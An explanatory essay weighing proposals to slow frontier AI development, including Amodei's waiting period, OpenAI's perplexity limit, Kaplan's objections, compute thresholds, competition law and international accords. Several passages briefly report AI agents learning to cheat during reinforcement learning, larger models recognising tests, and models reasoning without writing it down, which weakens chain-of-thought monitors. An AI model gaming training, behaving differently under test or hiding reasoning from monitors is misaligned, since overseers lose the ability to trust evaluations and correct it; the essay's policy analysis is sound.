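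Evaluators may also grow too close to the companies they assess. Few organisations have the skills for this work, and ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion, raised the problem of METR's "monopoly on trust". An evaluator who needs a company's invitation has a reason not to offend it. An evaluator who works beside a company's staff for months may also come to share their assumptions or hope for a job there. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised, and AI evaluators could accept the same rule. The podcast's guests also discussed jury duty for AI researchers, which would at least bring in evaluators who don't depend on being invited back.

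### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei published an outline of a law for frontier companies. Gupta summarises its five principles in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*.

- **Risk assessment:** companies would have to assess the dangers of a powerful model before training or deploying it.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and could block unsafe ones.
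- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement:** a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one.
- **Pacing the frontier:** the government could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

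Amodei wants this law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, whereas Anthropic's October draft bill would have overridden some state rules. He also thinks a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

Mowshowitz supports the first two principles but doubts that they would restrain anybody, because a company could satisfy the letter of the law by writing one risk report for the state and another for its own use. He accuses Anthropic of having already done something similar under California's SB 53. The fifth principle is the strongest because it would let an agency stop a training run. It is also the least developed, since Amodei has not specified the thresholds or what would count as a matching improvement in safety.

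### A waiting period for self-improvement

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose that a company always uses its newest model to build the next one, and that this work stops during the wait. The number of generations it can produce in a year is then

365 ÷ (days to build a model + days of waiting)

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
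|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 10 days | 37 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 6 | 4 |

When a new model takes about three months to build, a 14-day wait reduces the number of generations by only 13%. If AI could build its successor in a day, roughly the pace Hammond expected, a 90-day wait would cut 365 generations a year to four. The rule would therefore slow companies relatively little while people still do much of the work, but drastically if AI took over.

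A company would keep using its older model during the waiting period, so the rule would have less effect at first. Still, if each new model were used to improve the next, the process could advance by only one model per waiting period. A more serious weakness is that the rule limits the number of new models but not how much each one improves on the last. A company could also present a large improvement as an update to an existing model, so the law would need to define what counts as a new model.

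Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone, and presents the difference as a sign of the pressure to keep up in the race. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt, which makes sense but leaves Anthropic to decide which work qualifies. Teaching an agent to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

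Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

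Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check the 14-day rule. The delay itself was probably real, because Anthropic had disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The only evidence for the 14-day rule is Anthropic's own statement, but embedded evaluators could check it fairly easily if the company let them see the records of which research jobs used the new model.

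### Perplexity as a speed limit

About five hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed people's abilities. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two had suggested an annual cap on the most powerful AI as early as May 2023, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), an opinion column in Spanish.

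Altman and Brockman favour perplexity as the main measure, alongside other evaluations. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

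Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2, then 1/8, then 1/32. Their product is 1/512, and the cube root of that, the geometric mean, is 1/8. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 8, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, which they call the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models on a sample of its own program code that it had kept out of training. The middle two columns here show his figures after conversion.

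| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Reason usefully step by step |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki emphasises that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity score, and this is the best argument for his measure. Tests for hacking or biological weapons can find only the dangers that testers have thought of, while a limit on perplexity would stop companies before their models gained an ability that nobody had predicted. He fears that AI could produce many rapid improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that monitoring would not keep up.

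He therefore wants a first limit that companies would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the software that monitors a model's written reasoning, which becomes less useful as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. He has not proposed a number for the limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Reuters found he had not specified the milestone or who would verify it. Altman calls the plan "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints in full.

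Comparing companies' models would be difficult because each company divides text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/64, its perplexity on that word is 64. If another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, although both predicted the word equally well. Calculating perplexity per character instead of per token would solve this. Choosing the test text is harder, because a model trained on similar material will score better. An independent evaluator could keep a secret text and run every company's models on it.

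Pachocki also acknowledges that the loss can't reach zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and that nobody knows how low it can go. As models approach the floor, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger jumps in ability. Each limit would therefore have to be closer to the last, leaving less room for measurement error.

### Kaplan's three objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own model losses, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

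First, it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
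| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three successive Claude versions, from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

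Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure. A company near the limit would want a worse score, and it could get one by changing how it trains the model without making the model any weaker. This would cost almost nothing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). For instance, the company might leave the kind of text used in the test out of pretraining and teach the model that material later.

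Third, he objects that limiting pretraining would push companies to put more work into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI's agents also learned to cheat during reinforcement learning.

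Pachocki had already conceded the first point and proposed using "other measurements" as well, so the two companies are closer to agreement than their exchange suggests. Kaplan also wants to track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. A company could still game any measure it takes of itself. That risk would be smaller if evaluators could see the training process and question the staff who changed it.

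The third objection is strong but incomplete. Kaplan reports that Anthropic's larger recent models scored better on an automated test of misalignment, with Fable 5.2 at 2.67 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 at 3.19 (lower is better). This suggests that more pretraining might make models safer, but he warns that the larger models are also better at recognising a test. He also accepts that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Both stages can make a model more dangerous, so limiting either would encourage companies to do more of the other.

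### Limits on computation

An older measure is the computation used in training. The sponsors of the 2023 pause letter suggested it, and California, New York and Illinois use it in their laws. But the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations is now too high for the purpose. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

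If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a limit of 10^26 operations will allow a model that would have needed 8 × 10^26 at the start. The lower threshold that Anthropic proposed in June would cover more models, and McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because Anthropic trains models more efficiently. Limiting loss instead of computation has an advantage, since a better pretraining algorithm lowers the loss even when computation stays the same.

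In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the total computing power a company uses to make AI more capable, rather than the size of a single training run. This would also slow the search for better algorithms, because testing them takes a lot of computing power. The difficulty is deciding which activities count towards the limit. Counting everything a company does would be the simplest rule and impossible to evade, but it would also restrict safety research and customers' use of existing models. They would exempt some of that work and count doubtful cases as capabilities research. They would also ignore activities that use little computing power, which would reduce the number of disputes.

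### Competition law

In his September essay, Amodei raised the legal risk of a joint slowdown. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. Infobae reports that they accused the companies of agreeing to a slowdown that would restrict improvements to their products. The plaintiffs may have trouble proving an agreement, because publicly supporting the same essay does not necessarily amount to one. A signed commitment not to cross a perplexity limit would be much easier to prove.

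AI companies that agree to slow development for safety reasons might still break competition law. A society of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, because competition law does not allow an industry to decide for itself that competition is dangerous.

Congress could solve the problem by imposing a limit directly, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Samuel Hammond, quoted in Mowshowitz's August post on pacing, suggested that using Section 708 of the Defense Production Act would be faster. This section of the 1950 law lets the government approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against competition suits. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let makers of medical supplies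 coordinate. Under Hammond's proposal, AI companies could share safety practices, pay for independent evaluations and follow a common procedure for delays. The exemption would have to be narrow to prevent companies from using it to fix prices.

### Companies outside the agreement

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next training run. Google manager Logan Kilpatrick had said in September the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If only some of the leading companies slow down, the others will overtake them and the frontier will move almost as fast as before.

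The same applies to Chinese companies. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and he puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. If American companies halved their speed and Chinese ones did not slow down, that lead would last one to two years, about as long as the extra research time he wants. Chinese companies might also slow down somewhat, because they learn partly from American models.

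In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. Without a number, people can use "get ahead first" to justify postponing a slowdown forever. Anyone who supports a slowdown only once the lead is large enough should therefore say in advance how many months that is and who would measure it.

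Anyone can download an open-weight model and measure its perplexity without the developer's permission, which makes these models the easiest to check. They are also the hardest to control, because a developer can't withdraw a model after releasing it, and the people who download it can improve it with their own reinforcement learning. A limit would therefore have to bind developers before they release a model, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether developers of open models would accept one.

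### What a violation would cost

A company that broke a pacing promise would currently face no penalty beyond embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit from investors it had misled. Fines like those in the state laws would be too small to change much. The Wall Street Journal reported in December that OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year, a figure the company did not confirm. At that rate, it would take in $1 million, the maximum fine under California's SB 53, in under 11 minutes.

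Amodei's fifth principle includes the power to block a model, which would be a much stronger deterrent because a company earns nothing from a blocked model. If a company broke a waiting period, a regulator could also make its next one longer, so that the company would lose more time than it had gained by cheating. Altman and Brockman propose neither a penalty nor a body to impose one.

### The Accord, the Paris Call and the United Nations

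The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the main arrangement between the US government and the companies. Amodei says it recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Altman says that AI companies agreed under it to establish standards and best practices for safety, and he sees perplexity as a subject to discuss in that process. Standards could eventually include a limit on pace, but agreeing to write them commits the companies to much less than agreeing to stop at a certain score would.

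Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The alerts could be useful, since Hugging Face had to announce its break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible. But signatories can decide for themselves when testing is appropriate.

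António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries on 23 November to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His proposal is the broadest of the three efforts and the least binding. Guterres can't compel any government to take part, and the two countries that matter most have so far agreed only to a dialogue and a channel for incidents.

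### Too strong or too weak?

Accelerationists object that such limits would protect the companies proposing them. In Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that leading companies with many lawyers would write the rules and "close the club behind them". Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off.

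Audits and evaluators burden small companies more than large ones, but limits on capability would mainly slow the leaders. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier would delay the leading company but not those behind it. A perplexity limit would stop the leading companies from advancing while others caught up, though newcomers would have more reason to worry if the leaders could raise the limit whenever they were ready to pass it. A shared slowdown might also suit companies that are short of money, by giving everyone a reason to spend less. OpenAI might be one of them, since Infobae puts four of its computing contracts at about $710 billion, or 14 times its yearly revenue.

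People who want a halt think these plans are too weak because a waiting period delays superintelligence without preventing it. If nobody knows how to control such a system, developing four generations a year instead of 24 only postpones the disaster, unless researchers use the extra time to solve the problem. Mowshowitz, who thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate", wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country and company.

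The proposals for thresholds answer this objection better than the waiting period does. If companies could not pass a limit without adequate safeguards, development would stop there until someone built them. A strict threshold would be close to the prohibition the Future of Life Institute wants, while a lenient one would hardly slow anybody down. How strict it is depends on who decides whether the safeguards are adequate, and for now each company decides for itself. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but he has not described what evidence would convince him.
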